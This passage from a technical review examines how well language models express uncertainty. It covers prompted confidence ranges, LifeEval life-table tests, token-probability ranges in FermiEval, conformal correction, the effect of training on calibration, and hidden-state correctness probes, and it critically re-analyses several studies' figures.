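Bahaj and colleagues also report that the width of the ranges was unrelated to the imposed confidence level, with all correlations in the main experiment between −0.009 and 0.012. These correlations are not strong evidence that the models ignored the level, because they were calculated from raw widths and the answers differ enormously in size. The largest of the 1,606 MMLU answers, about 9.8 trillion, makes up half of their total. Suppose a model made every range twice as wide at 95% as at 60%, but one question in a thousand involved numbers so large that its widths dwarfed the others. The correlation would be only about 0.007, even though the model had responded to the level on every question.

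The flat hit rate is better evidence because it doesn't depend on units. It shows that any widening was too small to include many more true values. The models may still have widened their ranges, since some true values may already have been inside and others too far outside.

A second weakness is that each FinQA question depends on a particular company's report, but the prompt components that Bahaj and colleagues list don't include the report. If the models never saw the reports, their hit rates of 6% to 22% are weak evidence about their financial reasoning. The ranges were still overprecise, since a model without the necessary document should give an extremely wide range or decline to answer.

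The printed prompt also contains an error. It defines the lower bound as a number with only a "(100 − c/2)%" chance of the truth lying below it, where c is the imposed level, and the upper bound as a number with the same chance of the truth lying above it. For a 90% range, that puts a 55% chance on each side, which is impossible. The intended formula must be (100 − c)/2, which gives 5% on each side. This may be a typesetting mistake, and the prompt also includes the correct instruction that the model should be c% sure the answer lies between the bounds. But the paper doesn't print the numbers that the models received, so they may have had contradictory instructions. That could not fully explain the flat hit rates, because Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, also found roughly constant coverage as the requested level rose, using other questions and another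 prompt.

In an appendix, Bahaj and colleagues measure the relative width of each range by dividing its width by the larger bound, ignoring signs. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 on FinQA, 0.4 on the medical questions and 0.3 on MMLU. The ranges were relatively widest where the models did worst, which suggests that the models adjusted the width somewhat for difficulty even though they didn't follow the imposed level. But the comparison covers only three sets of questions, and a set with many answers near zero, such as small percentage changes, gets a high average for reasons unrelated to difficulty. For example, a range from −5 to 5 scores 2, while a range from 95 to 105 scores under 0.1.

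### Merging ranges and asking the model to revise them

Since each question had several ranges, Bahaj and colleagues tested whether combining them would help. The simplest method averages the lower bounds and upper bounds separately. In their example, the ranges 1 to 2 and 3 to 6 for the vaccine question become 2 to 4, which contains the correct answer. Another method takes the union, from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. They also showed GPT-4o-mini several ranges for a question, described as answers from a group of people, and asked it to choose the best one and then propose its own.

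| GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | FinQA | Medical | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range | 18.3% | 60.3% | 68.0% |
| Average of three ranges | 18.7% | 56.5% | 65.2% |
| Union of three ranges | 33.9% | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| Union of nine ranges from mixed levels | 55.0% | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Model's choice among three | 18.1% | 60.6% | 67.5% |
| Model's new range after seeing three | 14.9% | 51.0% | 58.9% |

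The figures are hit rates averaged over the five levels, except that the union of nine draws on all levels at once.

Averaging lowered the hit rate on two of the three sets. One outlying range can pull the average away from the correct answer. For example, if the correct answer is 3 and a model answers "3 to 3" twice and "10 to 20" once, the average is roughly 5.3 to 8.7, which excludes 3. Giving narrower ranges more weight did even worse, with a hit rate of 46.7% on MMLU.

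Taking the union can't lower the hit rate, because it only widens the range. Bahaj and colleagues report no interval score, so it isn't clear whether the extra hits were worth the extra width. On FinQA, a single range contained the truth 18% of the time, and the union of nine contained it 55% of the time. The model must often have put its ranges in quite different places when asked again, and a single range did not reflect that variation.

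GPT-4o-mini's choice among three of its own ranges was about as good as a random pick, and the new ranges it proposed were three to nine points worse. People usually improve when they see other people's answers, but those answers give them new information. GPT-4o-mini had only its own ranges to work from, so the comparison with people is not quite fair.

Bahaj and colleagues also added hints, such as a range that "the textbook" supposedly gives, to mislead the models and create doubt. GPT-4o-mini's hit rate on FinQA instead rose from 18% to between 45% and 50%. They had generated the hints around the correct answers and acknowledge that the hints mostly leaked information.

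### Newer models and unfamiliar statistics

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for 95% ranges on 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the true values from survey data and other large datasets. They chose combinations of characteristics, such as country, sex and job, that were unlikely to appear in any publication, so the models had to estimate the values rather than recall them.

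No model at any setting had coverage above 44%, and the worst had 9%. Larger models had higher coverage, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 9.5%. More reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model generate more text before it answers, widened the ranges but had no significant effect on coverage overall. Unanswered questions make the effort comparison somewhat less reliable. At low effort DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its text allowance and returned nothing usable 89% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro skipped about a fifth of the questions, apparently the harder ones.

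Hobor and colleagues then applied a conformal correction that scales with the width of each range. For held-out questions, they divided the distance between the model's best estimate and the truth by the full width of the range, and took a high quantile q of the results. The corrected range is:

```
estimate − q × width   to   estimate + q × width
```

This brought coverage close to 95% for most groups of questions. They report that q was typically between 2 and 5 and describe this as a two- to fivefold widening. But their formula adds q times the original width on each side of the estimate, so the ranges grew by a factor of about 4 to 10. For example, if a model estimates 20% with a range from 18% to 22%, and q is 3, the corrected range runs from 8% to 32%. Its width rises from 4 points to 24, a sixfold increase. By comparison, the narrowest human ranges that Soll and Klayman describe needed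 to be only about 2.5 times as wide.

The factor for the models may be too high, though. Each dataset had 100 questions and the correction used 30% of the answers, so it had at most about 30 for each combination of model and effort. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the conformal rule uses the largest score, so a single bad miss determines how much every range in the group widens.

The wording of the question may also have made the ranges narrower. The sample prompt uses the phrase "a 95% confidence interval" for the requested range. In a published survey, that phrase refers to sampling error, which is often only a point or two for a large sample. A model could have given that kind of interval, which leaves out the model's own uncertainty about the percentage. Hobor and colleagues did not test other wordings.

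Coverage was much higher in *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a forecasting test of 1,000 questions about numbers in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in the supply of silver. Eleven models could search a collection of older news articles before giving a 90% range. Coverage ran from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. All the models were overprecise, but newer ones were generally less so than their predecessors. Some of the answers may have been easy to look up. For example, one printed question is about how much annual climate finance rich countries agreed to provide by 2035, which governments had already settled in November 2024.

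Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko also used an interval score based on logarithms, so that missing by a factor of two is penalized equally whether the true value is in the dozens or the billions. Models with similar coverage can have different scores. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had coverage of 68.0% but a poor score, because its ranges were wide and still missed many true values.

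Qin and Andriushchenko asked three newer models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. The ranges widened as the level rose, but by too little, so the gap between claimed and actual coverage was largest at 95%. When the prompt didn't name a level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and its interval score got worse. So the near-total insensitivity to the requested level that Bahaj and colleagues found isn't a general property of language models. Newer models may handle the instruction better, or forecasts may suit the method better than facts do, since a model either remembers a fact or doesn't.

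The two studies disagree about the effect of reasoning effort. Qin and Andriushchenko found that Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort, and its interval score also improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two or three points, which is not far above chance variation with 1,000 questions, and GPT-5.1 peaked at medium effort. The prompts in this comparison included background information about each question. Reasoning may help more when a model has relevant facts than when it must estimate an obscure statistic with little information.

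Qin and Andriushchenko found that every model gave relatively wider ranges on questions where its estimate was further from the truth. This comparison between individual questions, rather than whole datasets, supports the idea that models can detect difficulty to some extent. But part of the pattern may be due to arithmetic. Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value, so an unexpectedly small true value raises both figures, even if the model did not detect that the question was hard.

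Researchers can also ask for a whole probability distribution. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) did this for 178 statistics about health, salaries and company funding. The model chooses a type of distribution, such as the normal bell curve, and sets its centre and spread. If a model's bell curves describe its uncertainty correctly, 80% of the true values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. On company funding, 80% of the true values lay within about three standard deviations for even the best models, so their distributions were less than half as wide as they should have been. But on salaries from the job site Glassdoor, the models were underconfident.

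Hobor and colleagues also used Glassdoor data, but they report overconfidence in every domain. The two studies used different models, exact questions and instructions. Renda and colleagues' prompt tells the model to describe its uncertainty about the overall figure, which rules out at least one misreading of the task. Their checks are evidence against wording as the explanation, since asking for percentiles instead of a centre and a spread made little difference. Changing the reasoning effort also had little effect. Still, the opposite results on similar data make it hard to treat a figure such as 44% as a fixed property of a model.

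### Fixing the range and asking for confidence

In the second design, the main difficulty is finding out how likely the range was to contain the truth. Each question has only one outcome, so researchers usually have to average over many questions that may differ in other ways. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* by using LifeEval, a test for which they could calculate the true probability of every answer.

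A LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers thus set the width of the range, while the model chooses its centre. The true probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which list the chance q(i) that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The chance that a person now aged a survives to age i is the product of the chances of not dying at each age in between. If the guess is k and the allowed error is r years, then:

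```
S(i) = (1 − q(a)) × (1 − q(a+1)) × … × (1 − q(i−1))

P(guess is close enough) = Σ S(i) × q(i),   for i from k − r to k + r
```

Suppose that 30, 31 and 32 of every 1,000 men aged 25 will die at ages 80, 81 and 82 respectively. A guess of 81 then has a 9.3% chance of being within one year. If the model's stated confidence is 35%, it is overconfident by about 26 percentage points, which can be calculated without waiting for an outcome. Michael and colleagues can also calculate the best possible guess for each question, which gives them an exact measure of difficulty. Reducing the allowed error makes a question harder without changing anything else about it.

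They tested eleven models on about 800 such questions. When the guess had to be within one year, average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were badly overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest.

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it doesn't require a desire to look clever. Moore and Healy's account of quiz scores rests on the same idea. Michael and colleagues also found the effect in ordinary question sets. On logic puzzles from law school admission tests, Llama 3.1 8B had 34% accuracy and 89% confidence. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, OpenAI's o3 had 98% accuracy and 76% confidence.

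The effect was much weaker in five models sold as reasoning models than in six ordinary chat models:

| LifeEval, averages | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that the guess was close enough | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
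| Confidences that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The best possible guesses would have been close enough 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed well and differed mainly in their confidence. In the fourth row, 0 means overconfidence doesn't depend on difficulty, and a value near 1 means confidence barely changes with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an old and small model, scored 0.996.

Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check all the answers for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Memorization doesn't fully explain the results, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and was nearly as well calibrated. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers excluded answers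 with any sign of the tables. But the comparison can't show that reasoning itself improved calibration, because the two groups of models differ in size and age as well as in training, and the prompts asked all of them to reason before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers class as a chat model, also had a difficulty score of 0.19, close to the reasoning models' average.

It is also unclear whether LifeEval measures overprecision because, as Michael and colleagues note, confidence in a single answer mixes overprecision with overestimation. The different allowed errors help a little, because they show how wide a belief would have to be to produce the stated confidence. If a bell curve described the models' beliefs, 34.2% confidence of being within one year would imply a standard deviation of about 3.4 years, while 80.5% confidence of being within 20 years would imply about 16 years.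 The true probabilities imply about 12 years in both cases. The models' average confidence therefore implies a belief that is much too narrow on the one-year question and somewhat too wide on the 20-year question.

If the models had held a single belief that was too narrow, they would have been overconfident at both distances. LifeEval instead found that their confidence changed too little when the range changed. This is closer to the flat hit rates of GPT-4o-mini, whose ranges hardly changed when the imposed confidence did. Both results could come from a model that has a reasonable internal estimate of its uncertainty but converts it poorly into the number requested, or from a model with no such estimate.

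## What do token probabilities add?

A model that states a narrow range may still have spread probability over many values outside it. With grey-box access, a researcher can check this by looking at the probabilities from which the decoding rule picked each token. If those probabilities are spread more widely than the stated range, the model had computed some uncertainty that the range left out.

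### Turning token probabilities into a confidence

The most direct score is the sequence probability, the product of an answer's token probabilities. To avoid penalizing long answers, researchers often use the geometric mean instead, a step known as length normalization. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_T:

```
length-normalized probability = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T)^(1/T)
```

The package by Bouchard and colleagues offers both, along with the lowest single token probability and several measures of how evenly the probability is spread over the top few tokens. These scores need no extra queries, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. If the model writes 130 as two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the sequence probability is 0.40, the length-normalized probability is 0.63, and the lowest token probability is 0.50. There is no general reason to treat any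 of these as the chance that 130 is correct.

Sequence probability and length-normalized probability differ more when a model reasons at length before answering. Suppose it writes 1,000 tokens, of which 990 are practically certain and ten have a probability of 0.5. The sequence probability is about 0.1% and the length-normalized probability is 99.3%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, tested length-normalized probability and two similar averages on mathematics problems with eight open models. These scores ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.73, but their ECE was between 0.33 and 0.42 because nearly all the scores were high. The ECE figures come from repeated subsamples, which must have contained a smaller share of right answers than the full tests. One model had an ECE of 0.44 on a test where it solved 82% of the problems, but a model with that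 accuracy can be overconfident by at most 18 points on average.

Li and colleagues also examined an earlier method that multiplies the probabilities of only the tokens most relevant to the answer. Calibration generally improved when they replaced those probabilities with a single constant for each model and dataset. The product then depends only on how many tokens the method selected, so much of the method's good calibration apparently came from the number of tokens rather than their probabilities.

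P(True) avoids the problem of length, since it is the probability of a single token, and it doesn't split probability between different wordings of the same answer. It could also be used for ranges, by asking whether the true value lies between two given numbers, but that would measure the model's confidence in the supplied range rather than the spread of its own answers.

### Numbers that span several tokens

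To build a range from token probabilities, a researcher needs the probability the model gives to each possible value. First-token probabilities don't provide this when numbers take several tokens. A model that puts 50% on "13" may be about to write 13, 130 or 13 million. To find the probability of a value between 80 and 140, the researcher would have to take every token sequence that spells a number in that range, multiply the probabilities along each sequence and add up the products. The probabilities of different spellings of one number, such as "1,300" and "1.3 thousand", also have to be added together. Length normalization doesn't help, because length-normalized scores don't add up to 1 across the possible answers.

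With an open model this is laborious but possible. Commercial services that return token probabilities typically give only the top alternatives at each position in the reply the model wrote. If the model wrote "13" and then "0", the researcher can see that "9" was another possible first token, but not what would have followed it.

A simple way to avoid the difficulty is to choose questions whose answers fit in one token. FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues' test, does this by asking for powers of ten.

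### How training changes the probabilities

Training may make even a complete distribution over values narrower than the model's knowledge warrants. Developers train a base model only to predict the next token of existing text, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If A follows a certain context 60% of the time and B 40%, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities are also 60% and 40%.

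Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that answer A has a 60% chance of being right and B has a 40% chance. Always answering A gives an average reward of 0.60, while answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training therefore shifts probability towards A, even though A has a 40% chance of being wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier findings that these reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right.

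*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops the first half of this argument into a theory. According to the theory, a base model will be calibrated over the meanings of its answers, not just over tokens, if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule it out. Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, because a model may not be able to predict the distribution of its answers before it has done the reasoning.

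The experimental evidence mostly agrees. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, which returns to next-token prediction on example answers, gave an ECE of 0.034. More reinforcement learning gave 0.135, slightly better than before, which the paper attributes to higher accuracy. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had a similar effect. So the damage to calibration seems to depend on the training objective, and further training can undo it.

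*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an old open model. Combining answers to several paraphrases of a question barely improved the base model's calibration, which was already good for each wording. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording. A narrow distribution from a chat model may therefore understate its uncertainty, since a paraphrase could produce another narrow distribution around a different answer.

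### Prompted and token-probability ranges on the same questions

FermiEval uses rough-estimate questions from Science Olympiad, a competition for school students. For example, the expected answer to how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania is 13, meaning 10¹³. Epstein and colleagues fitted their corrections on 500 questions and tested on another 500. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all now old, for ranges whose limits were whole powers of ten. On average, the 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time.

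GPT-4o-mini was the only one of the three whose provider returned enough token probabilities for the second method. The steps were:

1. Ask for the answer as a single integer and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens.
2. Rescale the probabilities of the integers so that they add up to 1.
3. Add integers to a set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability exceeds the requested level.
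4. For scoring, use the range from the lowest to the highest integer in the set.

| GPT-4o-mini | 90% ranges | 95% ranges | 99% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, prompted | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Coverage, token probabilities | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| Interval score, prompted | 27.9 | 55.6 | 237.6 |
| Interval score, token probabilities | 33.3 | 52.7 | 191.0 |
| Interval score, prompted with conformal correction | 20.8 | 42.7 | 109.0 |

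Token probabilities brought coverage much closer to the requested level, but they made the interval score worse at 90%, because the extra width added more to the score than the avoided misses removed. The penalty for a miss at 90% is 20 points for each power of ten between the true value and the interval, compared with 40 and 200 points at the two higher levels.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of the ranges' average width and average miss (counting hits as zero). If each method had given the same ranges at every level, its scores would differ only in the penalty for misses, so two scores would be enough to calculate both averages. From the 90% and 99% scores, the prompted ranges were about 5 powers of ten wide and missed by 1.2 on average, while the token-probability ranges were about 16 wide and missed by 0.9. The wider token-probability ranges therefore added about 11 points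 to the score at both levels, while their smaller misses reduced it by about 6 points at 90% and 58 at 99%. The estimate is crude because the ranges did change somewhat with the level, but using the 95% scores in place of the 99% ones also gives a difference in width of more than ten powers of ten.

Much of this width probably came from the fourth step. Suppose a model gives 60% to the exponent 3, 25% to 4 and 6% to 12. The 90% set is 3, 4 and 12, but the score uses the full range from 3 to 12, which has a width of 9. An unlikely but extreme integer can therefore make the range enormous.

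The two methods also differ in more than the source of the range. The prompt for stated ranges allowed brief reasoning, while the token-probability method read the first token of an integer-only reply, before any reasoning. Epstein and colleagues describe flattening or sharpening the token probabilities by an amount fitted on the 500 training questions, but elsewhere they say the method needs no such questions. It is therefore unclear whether the coverage figures include this adjustment. They also don't explain how they handled negative exponents. If a minus sign is a separate token, the first token of the answer −3 doesn't identify the exponent.

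### What conformal correction achieved

Epstein and colleagues applied the simple form of conformal correction, which widens every range by the same number of powers of ten. This correction brought coverage close to the target for all three models and lowered their interval scores by an average of 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

For GPT-4o-mini, the corrected ranges also had better scores than the token-probability ranges at every level. The correction widens all ranges equally, so it adds no information about which questions are hard. A model's own distribution could add this information by being wide on hard questions and narrow on easy ones. If GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities contained much of it, the token-probability method failed to turn it into better ranges. Only the prompted ranges received conformal correction, so a fairer test would correct both types of range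 to the same coverage before comparing their scores.

The corrected 99% ranges were probably too wide to be useful. If they missed on 1% of the questions, by an average of ten powers of ten, the misses contributed 20 points to GPT-4o-mini's score of 109. Width contributed the other 89, so the average range spanned 89 powers of ten. Even if the misses averaged 30 powers of ten, the average range would span 49, as a range from a thousandth to 10⁴⁶ does. Answers in FermiEval can be as large as 10¹⁰⁰, and at the 99% level a few very large misses determine how much the correction widens every range.

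### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

To explain the narrow ranges, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable distribution F over the possible values but uses only a slice of it in each reply. The slice contains a share β of the probability and begins at a random point I, anywhere from 0 to 1 − β. The model treats the slice as the whole distribution and reports a range that leaves out α/2 of the slice at each end. Writing F(L) for the share of the full distribution below the lower limit L, and F(U) for the share below the upper limit U:

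```
F(L)        = I + β × α/2
F(U)        = I + β × (1 − α/2)
F(U) − F(L) = β × (1 − α)
```

(The paper's appendix prints the last result as (1 − α)/β, which must be a slip, because it can exceed 1.) If F is well calibrated, coverage is β times the requested level. With β = 0.65, the predictions are:

| Requested level | Predicted coverage | GPT-4o-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | not tested |
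| 90% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% |

The fit is good, but at these levels the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from a hit rate that doesn't depend on the requested level. With 500 questions, chance alone can move each observed figure by about four points. The hypothesis fails at lower levels, which test it better. In Bahaj and colleagues' experiment, the same model's hit rates stayed nearly flat as the requested level rose from 60% to 95%, whereas the hypothesis predicts an increase of more than half. Allowing β to differ between questions doesn't help, because average coverage would still be proportional to the requested level.

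The hypothesis also implies that a model's ranges for one question will shift from reply to reply, since each reply uses a different slice. If three ranges are merged into one that runs from the lowest limit to the highest, the result should cover an average of β(1 − α) + (1 − β)/2 of the distribution. With β set to match GPT-4o-mini's average hit rate for single ranges in Bahaj and colleagues' data, the formula predicts that merged ranges will contain the truth 72% of the time on the medical questions and 75% on MMLU, close to the actual 71% and 76%. On FinQA, the prediction was 57% and the actual figure 34%, though the model may not have had the company reports it needed there, so its distribution was probably poor. The two close matches may be partly luck, because setting β this way assumes the proportionality that the flat hit rates contradict, but they still support the idea that each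 reply leaves out part of the spread.

Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their hypothesis, repeated queries can recover the full distribution without knowledge of β. The position F(L) is spread evenly from βα/2 to 1 − β + βα/2, so its α/2 quantile is α/2. To estimate a 90% range, a researcher would ask the model for one many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower limits and the 95th percentile of the upper limits. The paper reports no experiment with this method.

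An appendix suggests that reasoning could create the tunnel. Suppose half of a model's attempts at the pennies question lead to an exponent of 13 and half to 14, and at the end of each attempt the model gives 99% to the exponent it reached. That final token probability reflects how firmly the answer follows from the reasoning, but not the chance that the reasoning went wrong. If reasoning does create the tunnel, researchers should measure token probabilities before the model reasons, or average them over many attempts.

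### Which providers still return token probabilities

Most of the strongest commercial models no longer return token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* states that GPT-5.2 returns them only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and that requesting them from earlier models such as GPT-5 produces an error. *Using GPT-6* gives the same condition. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they never return token probabilities.

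Google offered token probabilities for Gemini models, then withdrew them for the 3.x models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced them on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user later reported that requests for them from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly stopped working. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and a reply on Google's developer forum described the change as intended for all the 3.x models. Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK 相容性* lists the token probability field as always empty in Claude's OpenAI-compatible interface.

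Researchers therefore can't repeat the FermiEval comparison on several models known to be overprecise. These models include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Qin and Andriushchenko tested, and GPT-6 Astra, whose 95% ranges contained the truth 46% of the time in *CausalDS* (2026), a test of estimating causal effects from data. For models like these, researchers outside the company can see only the text the model produces. With open models, they can compute every token probability, including those on branches the model didn't take, and read the hidden states that produced them.

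## Do hidden states show whether an answer is right?

Hidden states show, to a useful extent, whether an answer is right. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a correctness probe, that uses a model's hidden state to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right. These estimates are often far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. But a probe is much better at identifying which questions a model can answer than which of several answers to one question is right. Its calibration can also get much worse on questions harder than those in its training data.

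### How to build a correctness probe

1. Ask an open model several thousand questions with known answers, and save the hidden states it computes along the way.
2. Label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the answers are free text, a second language model usually does the marking.
3. Choose a layer and a token. The hidden state there is a vector h, typically of several thousand numbers.
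4. Train a classifier to predict the label from h, leaving the model itself unchanged.
5. Test the classifier on questions that played no part in training. All the answers to one question have to stay on the same side of this divide, because otherwise the probe can do well by memorizing the question.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability:

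```
z = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + … + w_d h_d + b
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88% and a sum of −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts the weights and the constant b to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for each right answer and −log(1 − p) for each wrong one. Like the penalty for next-token prediction, this penalty is lowest on average when the probabilities match the actual frequencies. Training therefore pushes the probe towards calibration, at least on questions like those in the training set.

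Classifiers more complicated than a linear probe don't seem to help. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds of classifier on five open models, with 600 training examples per subject area. Logistic regression gave the best-calibrated estimates of correctness, while small neural networks overfitted. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) also found a two-layer network no better than a linear probe. The choice of layer matters more. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied two models and found that probes worked best about 60–65% of the way through the layers.

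### Before or after the answer

A probe at the last token of the question uses a hidden state computed before the model writes anything, so it can only estimate whether the model will get the question right. It gives the same score to every answer the model might produce. A probe at a later token uses hidden states that also depend on the model's reasoning or answer.

The question-only version goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They sampled answers to each question from Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, then trained an extra output to predict whether a sample would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". They fine-tuned the models, whereas later work usually leaves the model unchanged. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) helped separate the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions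 a model could answer from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated on them. It also rose when the prompt included a relevant document, although training had used questions without documents.

Kadavath and colleagues point out that such a predictor might learn how hard a question is for any model instead of what this model knows. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this more directly by training classifiers on a model's own hidden states and on those of other models for the same questions. The model's own states gave better predictions on factual questions but had no advantage at any layer in mathematics, so a question-only probe for mathematics may mostly measure difficulty.

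Question-only probes can still be useful. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained them on trivia for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions better than the models' stated confidence did.

A probe is generally better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it reads the hidden states after the model has answered. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested probes before and after the answer on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Reading after the answer raised the probe's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.64 to 0.68 for Phi-4 and from 0.47 to 0.73 for Gemma 3 12B.

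But even when a probe is placed after the reasoning, its score mostly reflects the question rather than whether the particular answer is right. Xi and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and looked only at questions that got both right and wrong answers. Within these questions, the probe's AUROC was about 0.65 for one model and 0.64 for the other, well below its overall score. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as picking the most common answer.

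### Forecasts stated at 93%

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. It answers questions such as where a rapper's first court hearing will take place. Most prompts include several news articles, a request for the probability that the answer is right, and an explanation that the model's score will depend on a version of the Brier score.

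The researchers combined the hidden states from a whole stretch of text instead of using a single token. They tried three kinds of probe:

- A mean-pooling probe averages the hidden states over all tokens.
- An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that it learns, so some tokens count more than others.
- A covariance probe measures a small number of learned features at every token and records which pairs of features tend to be strong together.

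Attention probes discriminated well but were overconfident. Covariance probes discriminated about as well and were much better calibrated, so the researchers used one at layer 21 of 36. They tested it on 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions, then repeated the experiment with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model and questions | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
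|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, sports news | – | – | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera news | – | 0.59 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the main test, forecasts that Eternis-Forecaster stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it stated at 75% came true 44% of the time. The probe's estimates were not overconfident at the top of the scale, but they were no better than the stated numbers at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Recalibrating the stated numbers might therefore have worked as well, but Sarfati and colleagues don't report that comparison for forecasts.

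The figure of 0.044 is probably slightly optimistic too. The researchers trained 756 probes, one for each combination of type, layer and position in the text, and appear to have chosen the best combination using the same 3,020 forecasts. For the GLM models, they used separate questions to choose the combination, and the probes still had much lower ECE than the stated confidence. The AUROC advantage is less certain for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose reasoning often contained a draft of the answer. In the 423 usable cases without a draft, the probe's advantage fell to 0.055, with a 95% interval that included zero.

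The researchers tested probes on 580 answers to problems from the AIME and AMC, two American school mathematics competitions. For the standard Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.89, against 0.75 for the best alternative, and its ECE was 0.083 against 0.270. For a version further trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe still discriminated better (0.93 against 0.87), but the stated confidence, once relabelled using known answers, had slightly better ECE (0.125 against 0.143). Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels as a check did no better than chance.

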